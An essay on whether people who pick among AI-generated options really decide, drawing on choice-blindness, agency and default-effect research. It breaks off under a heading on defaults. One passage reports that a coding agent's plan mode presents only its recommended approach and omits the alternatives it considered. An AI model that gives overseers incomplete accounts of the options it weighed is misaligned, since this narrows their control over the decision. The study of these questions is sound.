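# Choosing among AI-generated options: the sense of authorship and actual control

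## What it means to decide when an AI supplies the options

People now make many decisions by choosing among options that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has written, filtered, ranked or recommended. They usually regard these decisions as their own, and their employers usually agree. Whether they are right depends on what deciding involves. Psychologists, economists, political scientists and philosophers studied versions of that question long before today's AI systems existed. They asked whether people know why they chose as they did, how strongly a pre-set option steers them, how much power comes from setting an agenda, and what it takes to control an outcome that a machine helps to produce.

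Suppose delivery costs have risen at a furniture retailer, and a manager asks an AI assistant for plans to cut them by a tenth within a year. The assistant offers three: hand all deliveries to a single carrier, close the smaller of two depots, or charge customers extra for small orders. It labels the depot plan "recommended". The manager reads all three, picks the depot plan and writes to head office, "I decided to close the depot."

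The three plans are the *option set*, the alternatives that reach the person who chooses. The manager is the *chooser*, a term that also covers someone who only approves a single proposal. Nothing happens to the depot until she answers, so the arrangement has a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must select or approve before the system's output takes effect.

### The stages of a decision

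The manager made the final choice, but the assistant had already shaped much of the decision by then. Splitting the decision into stages makes this easier to see.

| Stage | What it settles | Who did it in the manager's case |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | What the decision is for | The manager: a tenth off delivery costs within a year |
| Framing the problem | What kind of problem this is and what would count as a solution | Mostly the assistant, which took it to be about carriers, depots and fees; the manager's wording also pointed that way |
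| Generating options | Which possibilities anyone considers at all | The assistant |
| Filtering | Which of those possibilities reach the chooser | The assistant, which dropped a plan to reduce returned goods |
| Ranking or recommending | Which option stands out | The assistant |
| Selecting | Which option wins | The manager |
| Approving | Whether the winning option takes effect | The manager, whose job includes the right to close depots |

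She handled the first and last stages herself and left the middle ones to the assistant. Of those middle stages, filtering is the hardest for her to correct, because she can disagree with a recommendation she sees but can't object to the omission of a plan she never heard of. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) argues that, with AI output in general, people can only judge or reject a choice they notice. One of its examples is a web search on how the chance of having twins changes with a mother's age. The automatic answer gave surprisingly high rates for women over 35 and cited a source. The source page showed that the figures covered only patients of fertility clinics, and that the rate for younger women in the same list was even higher. The answer quoted each number correctly, and nothing on the results page would have prompted a reader to look further.

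Engineers have long divided decisions in this way. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, the human does everything. Over the next three, the computer first offers a full set of alternatives, then narrows them to a few, then recommends one. The manager's case falls between the last two of these. As *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) recounts, the model also separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so a decision may have no single level of automation. For companies, *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026) proposes a loop of trigger, decision, control and execution, in which people and AI systems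 can share any stage and one decision can set off others. People can also return to an earlier stage. If the manager had replied that both depots must stay open and asked for new plans, she would have taken over part of the framing.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of how the stages divide between people and AI in programming. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software on a user's behalf). An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and assigned each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. By this count, people mostly chose the ends and Claude the means, but the classifier's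 two categories don't suit a decision like the manager's, where the system proposes options and the person picks one.

### Choice architecture and defaults

*Choice architecture* is the way options are selected, ordered, described and pre-set before someone chooses. It includes the label on the depot plan and the order of the three plans. *Self++* (2026) describes an AI system that acts as a choice architect by making small changes to how much an option stands out and how much effort it takes, while the user still does all the selecting. Choice architecture also includes what is left out. A tutoring program may show buttons for a hint or another attempt but none for asking a teacher or opening a textbook, so *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) asks researchers to record the visible options before they credit an outcome to the learner's choice. A *default* is the option that takes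 effect if the chooser does nothing. The manager's recommended plan was not a default, since both depots would have stayed open if she had not responded. Some coding agents do use defaults. *Improve plan mode prompt*, a revision to one such agent's prompt, tells it to offer two to four options with a recommended default. If the user does not answer, the agent is to go ahead with the default and note it in the final plan as an assumption. The user has then not made that decision, though she may still catch the assumption when she reads the plan.

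### Four things that "I decided" can mean

The manager's sentence runs together four things that usually occur in the same person at the same time.

The *sense of agency* is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, their effects. It comes in degrees, and it can be wrong. For example, when a pedestrian presses a disconnected crossing button and the lights then change on a timer, the pedestrian feels that the press changed them. In fact, the press had no effect. The pedestrian also has no official authority over the traffic, and the red light is not a product of the pedestrian's own judgment.

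The *sense of authorship* is the belief that a decision or product is one's own and came from one's own judgment. For example, an employee reads a colleague's suggestion for a slogan and forgets the message. When the company adopts the slogan months later, the employee is sure of having thought of it first. The employee has a sense of authorship but took no action, had no influence over the company's choice or right to make it, and never felt in control of it.

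*Causal influence* is how much an outcome would have changed if a party's input had been different. Suppose a clerk accidentally deletes one supplier from a spreadsheet and never finds out. The director, who would have picked that supplier, picks another. The clerk changed the result without feeling in control of it, believing they had decided it, or having the right to decide it.

*Formal authority* is the recognised right to make a decision. Suppose a director must approve every large purchase. While the director is asleep on a plane, an assistant follows a standing instruction and applies the director's electronic signature to a purchase. The director has formal authority over the purchase but does not yet know about it.

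Different parties can also hold formal authority over different actions. Zheng and colleagues point out that one party may have permission to propose, another to approve and a third to stop, and that whoever controls which alternatives appear can shape a decision without having the right to approve it. Economists call effective control over what is decided *real authority*, and *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies the term to firms that use AI. Lawmakers have their own definitions of a human decision.

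The manager clearly has formal authority, and her message suggests that she has both the feeling and the belief. Her causal influence is harder to determine. If she had picked the delivery charge, the depot would have stayed open, so her selection made a difference. If she would have picked the delivery charge had the assistant put its label on that plan, the label made a difference too. Both can be true, just as two people who each hold one of the two keys to a safe can each prevent it from opening. Their shares of influence need not add up to 100%, so showing that the assistant had a great deal of influence does not by itself show that the manager had little.

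Her "input" is also ambiguous. If it means her click, she had complete influence over which of the three plans went ahead. If it means her judgment, including her knowledge of the depots and her view of what matters, her influence depends on whether a manager with different knowledge and priorities would have ended up with a different plan. Where everyone in her position takes the recommended plan, her judgment doesn't affect the outcome, even though her click settles it. Much of the disagreement about AI-made options depends on which meaning people have in mind.

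### When the sense of authorship is an illusion

A sense of authorship is illusory when it exceeds the person's causal influence. The manager's sense of authorship can therefore be accurate even though a machine wrote the plans. If she thinks "I picked the best of the three plans I was given", and her own weighing of them settled the choice, she is right. She is under an illusion if she believes her weighing settled it but would have taken whichever plan carried the label. People can also underestimate their influence, like the clerk who could have stopped a payment and afterwards insists that the computer made it.

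Judging whether a person's sense of authorship is accurate requires care about what they claim to have authored. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) quotes a writer who had worked with an AI writing assistant and put their own contribution at "around 80–85%" because the text described their own experiences. The writer granted that the assistant had helped to formulate most of the words, so the figure is reasonable for the content but too high for the wording. In *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026), a participant asked an AI editor for grass and received a Swedish lake. She still held that "I'm the one who decides whether I want to keep it that way". She was right that the selection was hers, and she knew that the lake was not her idea, so she seems to have had an accurate belief about a limited kind of control.

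Her case also shows that a false feeling of control differs from a false belief about where an idea came from, though people often treat the two errors as one. The manager may remember correctly that the assistant wrote every word of all three plans and still be wrong in feeling that nothing steered her choice among them. A writer may be wrong about which sentences came from the AI and yet have had full control over whether each one stayed. The second error is likely when AI text blends into a draft, because, as *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) notes, writers may then have difficulty tracking what originated with them. Marking the AI's sentences in another colour would help that writer but not the manager, who already knows the source. Some researchers measure the two separately. The questionnaire in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) has separate questions on ownership, control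 and authorship, each asked about the idea, the style, the process and the finished work.

Being satisfied with a choice, or having many options, does not show that a person made the decision themselves. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) observes that framing, sequence and gentle repetition can make a course of action feel like the user's own, and that someone who has gradually handed over their judgment may be entirely satisfied. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) distinguishes selecting an option from "opting", the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term for facing a step that is life-changing and hard to reverse as one's own, aware of what it rules out. A person can select from a ranked list of careers without opting in this sense, and Ji argues that a longer list would not help. Ji is writing about decisions that shape a whole life, so the argument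 applies only partly to suggested replies and delivery costs.

### Where people choose among AI-made options

The everyday settings differ mainly in how many stages the system takes over. In the smallest case, an email or messaging program suggests a few short replies, and the user can tap one or type something else. When a system drafts a longer text, it often offers only one version, and the writer exercises control by editing it. Hiring software may score hundreds of applicants and pass a dozen to a recruiter, who interviews them carefully but never meets the rest. Military staffs have traditionally prepared several alternative plans, called "courses of action", for a commander to choose from, and AI systems can now draft these too.

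How an AI supplies options is easiest to inspect in coding agents, because companies publish much of how they work. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude needs direction it writes both the questions and the possible answers, up to four questions at a time with two to four options each. Developers can add an "Other" field so that users may answer in their own words. In its "plan mode", Copilot, a competing agent, asks clarifying questions, writes a plan and waits for the user's approval to begin, which GitHub (2026) says helps users "stay in control". But a plan may leave out the options the agent rejected. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, read the instructions that Claude Code received in its own plan mode and found that the final plan was to contain "only your recommended approach, not all alternatives". The reason appears to be brevity, since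 the same instructions ask for a plan that is quick to scan, and the agent is also supposed to ask the user questions along the way. Still, a user who approves such a plan sees one option where the agent may have considered several. She can refuse it or ask for changes, but she has to think of the alternatives herself.

The stakes are higher at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) divide decision-making in AI research into "direction-setting", or choosing the questions and experiments, and "authorization", or approving steps that would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as releasing a model. People still do both at the highest level, but Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to begin handing them to AI agents soon. They cite one Anthropic project in which agents designed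 every experiment and the only meaningful part left to a human was setting the direction. That person acted at the start of the process, whereas someone who only authorizes acts at the end, on proposals that others have shaped. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) warns that keeping the final choice over what an AI has produced does not by itself establish control over the action that follows.

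### Four views of the manager's claim

There are four views on whether the manager was right to write "I decided". On the first, her feeling of having decided is poor evidence that she did, because people readily feel that they chose things that something else settled for them. The second gives most of the power to whoever frames the options, so the assistant, or the company that trained it, decided what mattered when it reduced every possible response to three plans. On the third, picking from a list someone else wrote is real control as long as the chooser can compare the options and reject them all, as ministers do with their officials' advice and patients with their doctors'. On the fourth, the answer depends on the conditions of the choice, such as the manager's time, knowledge and practical freedom to refuse, and human choices must, in the words of *Human-controllable AI* (2025), "truly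 shape the ultimate outcome".

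## The case that the feeling of having decided is unreliable

The furniture manager's evidence that she decided to close the depot is that she felt in control when she picked the plan and can explain why she picked it. According to a long line of work in psychology, neither the feeling nor the explanation comes from observing what caused her choice. People infer that they caused something, and why, from clues such as what they were thinking just beforehand and what usually leads people to act that way. They do this so quickly that the result feels like direct knowledge. A bystander with the same clues could reach the same conclusion as the manager, and both could be wrong.

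These inferences are often correct. Someone who leans on a shelf and hears a crash behind it has probably knocked something over. To show that people rely on the clues, psychologists therefore create situations where the clues are present but the person did not cause the event.

### Apparent mental causation

The best-known account of the inference comes from the social psychologist Daniel Wegner, who proposed with Thalia Wheatley in 1999 that people feel they willed an action when they take one of their own thoughts to be its cause. They called this *apparent mental causation*. The feeling depends on three conditions: the thought comes just before the action (*priority*), it fits the action (*consistency*), and the person sees no other likely cause (*exclusivity*). For example, a guest at a party thinks about olives, and a moment later her hand is in the olive bowl. If the thought had come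 an hour earlier, if it had been about her coat, or if a friend had just pushed her hand towards the bowl, she would feel less sure that she had reached for an olive on purpose. Her feeling would be the same whether the thought moved her hand or some unconscious process produced both the thought and the movement. Wegner therefore argued that the feeling can't settle whether conscious thoughts cause actions, though he did not claim that they never do.

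Wegner and Wheatley tested the idea in an experiment known as "I Spy". Madary (2022) describes the set-up in *The Illusion of Agency in Human–Computer Interaction*. Two people rested their hands on a small board on top of a computer mouse and together moved a cursor over a picture full of small objects, stopping it every so often. One was a genuine participant and the other secretly worked for the experimenters. The participant heard music and occasional words through headphones, and believed the partner heard the same sort of thing. In fact the partner heard instructions, which on some trials were to stop the cursor on a particular object, such as a swan. On those trials the participant heard the object's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

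The 51 participants then rated each stop from 0 (they had merely allowed it) to 100 (they had intended it). When the partner had forced the stop, the ratings averaged roughly 60 if the word came 5 seconds or 1 second beforehand, and roughly 45 if it came much too early or too late. The partner chose where the cursor stopped in all of these cases, so the timing of the word alone changed how strongly participants felt they had intended the stop. Madary writes that the participants falsely reported having intended the stop, which is a little too strong. A rating of 60 is near the middle of the scale, and because both people had their hands on the board, a participant could reasonably have thought that they had stopped the cursor together.

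An AI-made option set supplies most of the same clues. The manager reads about closing the depot, thinks about closing it, and clicks the plan that matches her thought, much as the participant heard "swan" and then saw the cursor stop on one. Only exclusivity is in doubt, because she can see the "recommended" label. Madary argues that phones and computers encourage this sort of error. Designers aim for screens that respond predictably and smoothly, and these cues produce a sense of agency. Users may therefore feel in control of taps that are automatic reactions to whatever has just appeared.

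### The comparator model and intentional binding

According to the *comparator model*, when the brain sends a command to move a hand, it predicts what the person will see and feel, then compares the prediction with what the senses deliver. The movement feels like the person's own if the two match, and as if it came from outside if they don't, as when someone jogs the person's elbow. Only the person who moves has this prediction, so on this model their sense of agency is more than a bystander's guess. Many researchers now think people rely on both prediction and inference after the fact.

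Even if the model is right about movements, it explains little about the manager's choice. Her brain can predict that the mouse will click and that the screen will highlight the depot plan. A match between the prediction and the result shows that she clicked, but not why she preferred that plan to the other two.

Some versions of the model extend the comparison from movements to goals, so that people feel they chose an outcome when it matches what they wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people get the outcome they wanted after a movement that went wrong. They showed 80 people 38 pairs of faces for three seconds each, then hid the faces behind pictures of playing cards. Participants moved a cursor to the face they found more attractive. On some trials, the computer dragged the cursor to the wrong card but then revealed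 the face the participant had wanted. In 59% of these trials, the participant rejected that face and pressed a button to say they preferred the other one, compared with 1.6% of trials in which nothing had gone wrong. Participants were very confident in their mistaken rejections, and they seem to have inferred their preference from where the cursor had gone. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people don't routinely check outcomes against a clear record of what they intended. The result may depend on people having only weak preferences between strangers' faces.

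Researchers have also looked for a way to measure the sense of agency without asking people whether they did something, a question that sounds odd when nobody else could have done it. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues had people press a key while watching a rotating clock hand, and a tone followed 250 milliseconds later. Participants reported where the clock hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. Compared with trials that had only a key press or only a tone, they placed the press slightly later and the tone slightly earlier, so the gap seemed shorter than it was. The perceived gap did not shrink when the participant's finger moved involuntarily. Psychologists call the effect *intentional binding*, and many treat a shorter perceived gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. The effect is weaker when someone orders the participant to act.

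There are good reasons to doubt that binding measures agency alone. People show weaker binding when they watch someone else act. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that it also occurs when a machine presses the button, so people may perceive two events as closer together in time simply because they believe that one caused the other. Even if binding measured agency perfectly, it would only concern the link between a press and its effect. The manager could show strong binding between her click and the confirmation message whether her own judgment or the label had determined which plan she clicked on.

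### How magicians force a choice

Stage magic offers a closer parallel to choosing from a prepared list. In a *force*, the magician determines which card a spectator ends up with, while the spectator believes the choice was free. Some forces steer the choice itself. For example, the magician flicks through the deck, showing one card slightly longer than the rest, then asks which card the spectator has in mind. *The apparent action causation* (Pailhès and Kuhn, 2020) cites an experiment in which 98% of people picked that card and still felt that they had chosen freely. A "recommended" label would work similarly if it made one plan stand out and the manager did not realise how much that influenced the choice.

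In other forces, the spectator chooses freely, but her choice doesn't affect the outcome. Pailhès and Kuhn studied one called the Criss-Cross force. The magician starts with a known card on top of the deck. The spectator lifts off as many cards as she likes and sets them down. The magician lays the rest of the deck crosswise on top of her pile, distracts her briefly with a question, then lifts the upper pile away and invites her to take the card she supposedly cut to. She gets the card that was on top of the deck from the start, wherever she cut.

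In Pailhès and Kuhn's first experiment, 60 people cut a deck in a university café. The experimenter gave half of them the forced card and the other half the card they had cut to. Before looking at the card, participants rated their control over it from 0 to 100. The average rating across both groups was 47, with no clear difference between them, and only two of the 30 people given the forced card worked out what had happened. Pailhès and Kuhn calculated that the data were about 3.8 times as likely if the groups felt equally in control as if they didn't, which they call moderate evidence. With only 30 people in each group, a modest difference in either direction remains possible.

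Pailhès and Kuhn asked 91 magicians to rate how much various factors contribute to the trick, and the magicians rated the pause and the distracting question highest. The second experiment, with 90 people, compared the usual routine with a version that had a pause but no question and a version that had neither. Only four people saw through the trick, and they were spread across all three versions. Most participants misremembered what the experimenter had done with the cards.

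In the third experiment, the researchers numbered the backs of the cards so that attentive participants could see that the card they were offered had been on top all along. They performed the Criss-Cross force for 30 people. For another 30, they left out the cross. The participant cut the deck, and the experimenter pointed to the original top card and said it was theirs. Five people in the Criss-Cross group and 14 in the other realised that their cut had made no difference. Pailhès and Kuhn suggest that people replace an unfamiliar sequence with the one they expect, in which they cut to a card and then get it. Participants who noticed that their cut had no effect reported less control than those who didn't, so the feeling does respond to what people believe about cause and effect.

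Only the first of these experiments compared a forced outcome with a controlled one, and its ratings were fairly low for both. Participants often explained low ratings by saying that the experimenter had told them which card to take, or that they couldn't see its face. Few people, then, felt fully in control of the card. Also, unlike the spectator's choice, the manager's click changes what happens. An option set would work like the Criss-Cross force only if her choice didn't affect the outcome, as when all three plans would close the depot in different ways, and she failed to notice.

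Magic tricks can also make people feel less control over choices they make freely. The Psychologist's *Using a cocktail of magic and fMRI, psychologists implanted thoughts* (2016) describes an experiment in which Jay Olson and colleagues at McGill University asked volunteers to lie in a mock brain scanner and think of any two-digit number. In one task they told the volunteers that the machine would read the number from their minds, and in the other that it would put a number there. Both times, a researcher appeared to write down the machine's number in advance but actually used a conjuring trick after the volunteer had named it. The volunteers chose freely in both tasks, but they felt less control and took longer to choose when they believed that the machine was influencing them. A second experiment had the same result, and some volunteers in it described "a voice" or a force that pulled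 them towards a number. The researchers left out a few people who doubted that the scanner could influence them, so the result applies to those who believed the story. It suggests that someone who hears that an AI has steered her may disown a decision that was her own.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

The manager can also give reasons. She might say that the smaller depot was half empty and that customers hate extra charges. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their choices and offer a plausible cause instead. In their best-known demonstration, they asked people to compare four identical pairs of stockings in a row and say which was the best. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them named its position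 as a reason, and they talked about differences that did not exist.

Any list has an order, so using an AI system that never recommends anything doesn't protect a chooser from this kind of influence. But people had no good reason to prefer one pair of stockings, so no such reason could counteract the effect of position. The manager's plans differ in ways that matter to her, so her reasons could have partly determined her choice.

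Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden found a way to test people's explanations by asking them to justify a choice they had not made. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the design of their first experiment, from 2005. In each of 15 trials, a participant looked at photographs of two women and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected by the end of the experiment. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

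The Lund group called this *choice blindness*, meaning that people fail to notice when the option presented as their choice is not the one they chose. The rate varies with the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps with neutral faces and 18% with sad ones, including swaps they mentioned afterwards. When Vogel and colleagues swapped faces on a computer without interfering with the cursor, participants accepted the wrong face in 77% of trials.

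### Moral and political opinions

People usually care more about their moral opinions than about which stranger is more attractive. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether they would also fail to notice a change to those opinions. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). Some people rated general principles and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. As participants turned the pages, glue on the back of the clipboard peeled off a strip of paper and revealed reworded statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

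The researchers reversed two statements for each person and asked for an explanation. Participants spotted about 41% of the reversals at once, and 69% of them accepted at least one. Independent raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. These participants missed the change and also supplied arguments for it themselves. Everyone who noticed a reversal attributed it to their own mistake, such as misreading the statement, and virtually nobody suspected a trick.

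The same group used the method during the close 2010 Swedish general election, between a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. In Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 113 voters rated their agreement with 12 policies that divided the coalitions, while the experimenter secretly filled in an answer sheet that favoured the other side. The voters then explained some of the altered answers as their own. They corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and 92% of the voters accepted a total score that put them in the opposing camp. On a 100-millimetre scale from one coalition to the other, their voting intention moved an average of 16 millimetres towards the false score, compared with less than 2 millimetres among 47 voters whose answers were not altered. About 10% of those with altered answers switched sides. The paper's larger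 figure, that 48% were willing to consider switching, includes people who were undecided before and after the experiment.

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) repeated the study before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Face to face, 56 people detected 40% of the altered answers that they had to justify. Online, people failed to ask for a correction in 55% of 4,848 cases. The blindness to altered answers reappeared, but the shift in voting intentions did not. None of the face-to-face participants who had a preferred candidate switched to the other one. Online participants were told that a complex algorithm had found their opinions closer to the candidate they opposed. Of these, 5% changed their intention, compared with 3.9% of people whose answers had not been altered, a difference that could easily be due to chance.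 To explain why they did not switch, voters said that they had strong feelings against the other party, or that the questions had missed what they cared about.

Two experiments in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) provide evidence that people's attitudes can shift for some time after they believe a false record of their earlier opinions and make up reasons for it. According to Vogel and colleagues, such changes can persist for at least a week. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback had a milder effect, leading Democrats and Republicans to see themselves, at least for the moment, as more open to competing candidates. The paper proposes that people treat their own survey answers as behaviour and infer their views from them, which fits the wider case that the feeling of having decided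 is unreliable.

If the same happens with AI-made options, the manager might click on the depot plan because of its label, defend it in a paragraph to head office, and come to believe what she wrote. By the time anyone asked, she would sincerely believe in the plan, but she would have formed that belief after choosing it.

### Choosing between answers written by an AI

Wu studied choice blindness using text written by an AI system. The participants did the work of annotators, who help AI companies train language models to give better answers. Annotators see two possible answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and the company then trains the language model to score well on those predictions. This method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, assumes that an annotator's choice reflects a reasonably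 stable judgment.

Wu recruited 50 people online through Prolific and had each of them compare 20 pairs of answers. After half of the comparisons, Wu showed them the chosen answer alone on a new page and asked why it was better. On four of these 10 pages, Wu instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. When they missed a swap, their justifications were about as long as those for answers they had actually chosen, and took about as much time to write.

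One pair of answers explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose the answer that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page displayed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant gave this mistaken description as a reason for preferring that answer, praising its "specific and accurate information" because it identified Lucifer as "the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun".

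The headline figure should be read with care, because participants could fail to object to a swap without making up a reason for it. Wu had language models sort the 200 justifications by content and checked the results by hand. In 21%, the participant described something that only the swapped answer contained, as in the Lucifer case. Another 35.5% were too vague to trace to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". A further 34.5% matched the answer that the participant had originally chosen, perhaps because these participants remembered their choice and did not read the swapped text closely. Altogether, 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, including nine who described the manipulation at the end of the study but had never objected to a swap.

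Some features of Wu's design also make missed swaps more likely. Participants had no personal stake in the answers, and the page did not show the two answers side by side, as professional annotation tools often do. Having to write a reason may have made people read more carefully, or it may have pushed them to write something regardless. Still, people who pick an AI's draft from a list and later have to defend it are often in a similar position, because the text is unfamiliar and they can't see the alternatives.

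Wu also tested how AI training would be affected if many of the recorded preferences were wrong. Swapping a sixth of the labels halved the strength of the preferences that a smaller reward model learned, while a larger model required swapping about a third for the same effect. The usual accuracy test barely showed the damage at first, falling by less than one percentage point when a tenth of the labels were swapped. In ordinary annotation, however, the software records the click before anyone could mislead the annotator about it. Companies should therefore worry more that the clicks themselves depend on wording and layout. Choice blindness makes this more plausible but does not measure it.

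### People may notice and say nothing

Choice blindness experiments usually count a swap as missed if the participant doesn't mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice and keep quiet. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer and swapped eight choices for each person. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the altered trials from a sheet of all the pairs. They identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Ten participants had reported no swaps at all, and nine of these said they had taken the false outcomes to be part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key. Participants' pupils also widened more after swaps than after normal trials, as pupils do when people are surprised,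 even when they had reported nothing.

This is a serious problem for the simplest reading of the earlier studies. A participant who knows the photograph is wrong but explains the choice anyway, out of politeness or indifference, has not lost track of what they chose. But the new evidence is weaker for faces, which the original experiment used. In a second study by Grassi and colleagues, which used black-and-white faces, the 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, and more than a third of all the pairs they pointed to had not been swapped. Identifying a swap afterwards also doesn't prove that someone noticed it at the time. A person who sees both photographs again and remembers preferring the other one can work out that a swap must have happened. The Lund researchers had also tried to make it easy to speak up, by promising not to judge anyone's opinions and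 by asking increasingly direct questions at the end. They took participants' evident surprise at the explanation as a sign that most had noticed nothing. The published rates probably overstate how often people are unaware of a swap, by an amount that depends on the material.

People are also harder to fool about things they care about. In the moral survey, the more strongly people agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to notice its reversal, although they still missed 31% of reversals when their original answer had been at the end of the scale. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children caught about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and their own results show that people reported more swaps when they had been confident in their choice. Some of the unreported swaps were probably changes of mind by people who had barely preferred one picture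 to the other. However, how committed people say they are in general is a poor guide to whether they will notice a change. Swedish voters who called themselves politically engaged, or certain of their views, corrected no more altered answers than anyone else.

The manager is therefore most at risk when the three plans seem about equally good to her, or when she knows little about how they differ. If she has run the smaller depot for ten years, a label is less likely to determine her choice without her noticing.

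### What philosophers dispute

Philosophers have objected to drawing a general conclusion from particular errors. Eddy Nahmias, in a 2002 review of Wegner's work, accepted that the feeling of will can go wrong but denied that this makes it an illusion in ordinary life. Optical illusions show how vision works, and nobody concludes from them that people can't see. He also argued that control depends less on the feeling at the moment of acting than on whether a person's earlier conscious deliberation and plans shape what they do, which an experiment about where a cursor stops doesn't test.

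Alfred Mele argues that conscious decisions have effects, citing research in which people decide in advance when and where they will do something. One study looked at women who strongly intended to examine their breasts for lumps during the next month. All of those who had written down a time and place did so, compared with 53% of the others. That gap is hard to explain if conscious plans have no effect. Lottery studies by Klusowski and colleagues also suggest that choosing does not automatically inflate people's sense of control, since people who picked their own ticket generally did not think it was more likely to win.

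These replies work well against the claim that conscious will is always an illusion. They are less reassuring about AI-made options, because the comparison with vision assumes that misleading conditions are rare. A person who asks an assistant for plans several times a day repeatedly reads a suggestion just before she acts, in words she can easily adopt as her own thought. Experiments with cursors and cards can't establish how often this misleads her, so it has to be studied in these systems and the people who use them.

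People can fail to notice a swap and still have made a choice. In the face experiments, participants looked at two photographs and picked one before anyone interfered. Their mistake came later, when they accepted a different photograph as the one they had picked. A diner who orders fish, receives chicken and eats it without complaint still chose the fish. The manager's situation is different because she got the plan she clicked on, and the doubt is about what led her to click. The stockings and the lingering card are closer to her case than any swap, because in both something steered people before they chose.

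The manager's second piece of evidence is that she can give reasons for her choice. But in Wu's study, when answers were swapped, people defended ones they had rejected at about the same length and speed as ones they had picked. That she can easily explain the depot plan is therefore poor evidence that her reasons settled the choice, though they may well have.

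## The case that whoever frames the options holds the power

Suppose the manager ignored the "recommended" label, compared the three plans carefully, and can correctly explain why she preferred to close the smaller depot. On the second view of her claim, the assistant may still have held most of the power, because it chose which plans she compared. This view comes mainly from economists and political scientists who studied voters, committees and company bosses. In their models, a chooser can know what she wants, understand her options and pick the best one, while the person who wrote the options gets most of what he wanted.

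Setting the default is the simplest way to influence a choice by arranging the options, and researchers have measured its effect many times.

### Defaults and organ donation

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and to say whether they would be organ donors. Some read that residents were not donors unless they signed up (*opt-in*), and 42% agreed to donate. Others read that residents were donors unless they objected (*opt-out*), and 82% stayed donors. People in both groups could change the default with one click. A third group had no default and had to answer, and 79% said yes.

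Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In four opt-in countries, between 4% and 28% of people had agreed to donate, while in the opt-out countries at least 86% counted as donors. But that figure includes everyone who had never thought about the question, and it is a poor guide to how many transplants take place, because families and hospitals also affect whether organs are donated. *Crowding Out Effects of Opt-Out Defaults* follows countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023. The number of deceased donors rose by 7%, which could easily be chance, while the number of living donors fell by 29%, apparently in part because people came to believe that there were enough organs. The default had a huge effect on how many people were registered as donors, but a much smaller effect, if any, on how many donated organs after death.

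The 2003 experiment also asked about an imaginary decision. Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, gave 1,043 Massachusetts residents the chance to change their real donor status. Some saw a box they could tick to join the register, and others had to answer yes or no. In the 2003 experiment, requiring an answer had produced 37 percentage points more donors than opting in, but with real registrations it produced no more, and perhaps slightly fewer. Kessler and Roth could not test an opt-out default, which American law does not allow for organ donation, so their study does not challenge the best-known part of the 2003 result. Still, the size of an effect on imagined choices is a poor guide to its size on real ones.

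Replications have also had mixed results. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues repeated the organ donation experiment and a related study about consenting to receive health information. According to FORRT's *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, part of a public record of replications, they found no default effect in the health study, but people consented more often when the wording was positive.

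### Why people keep the default

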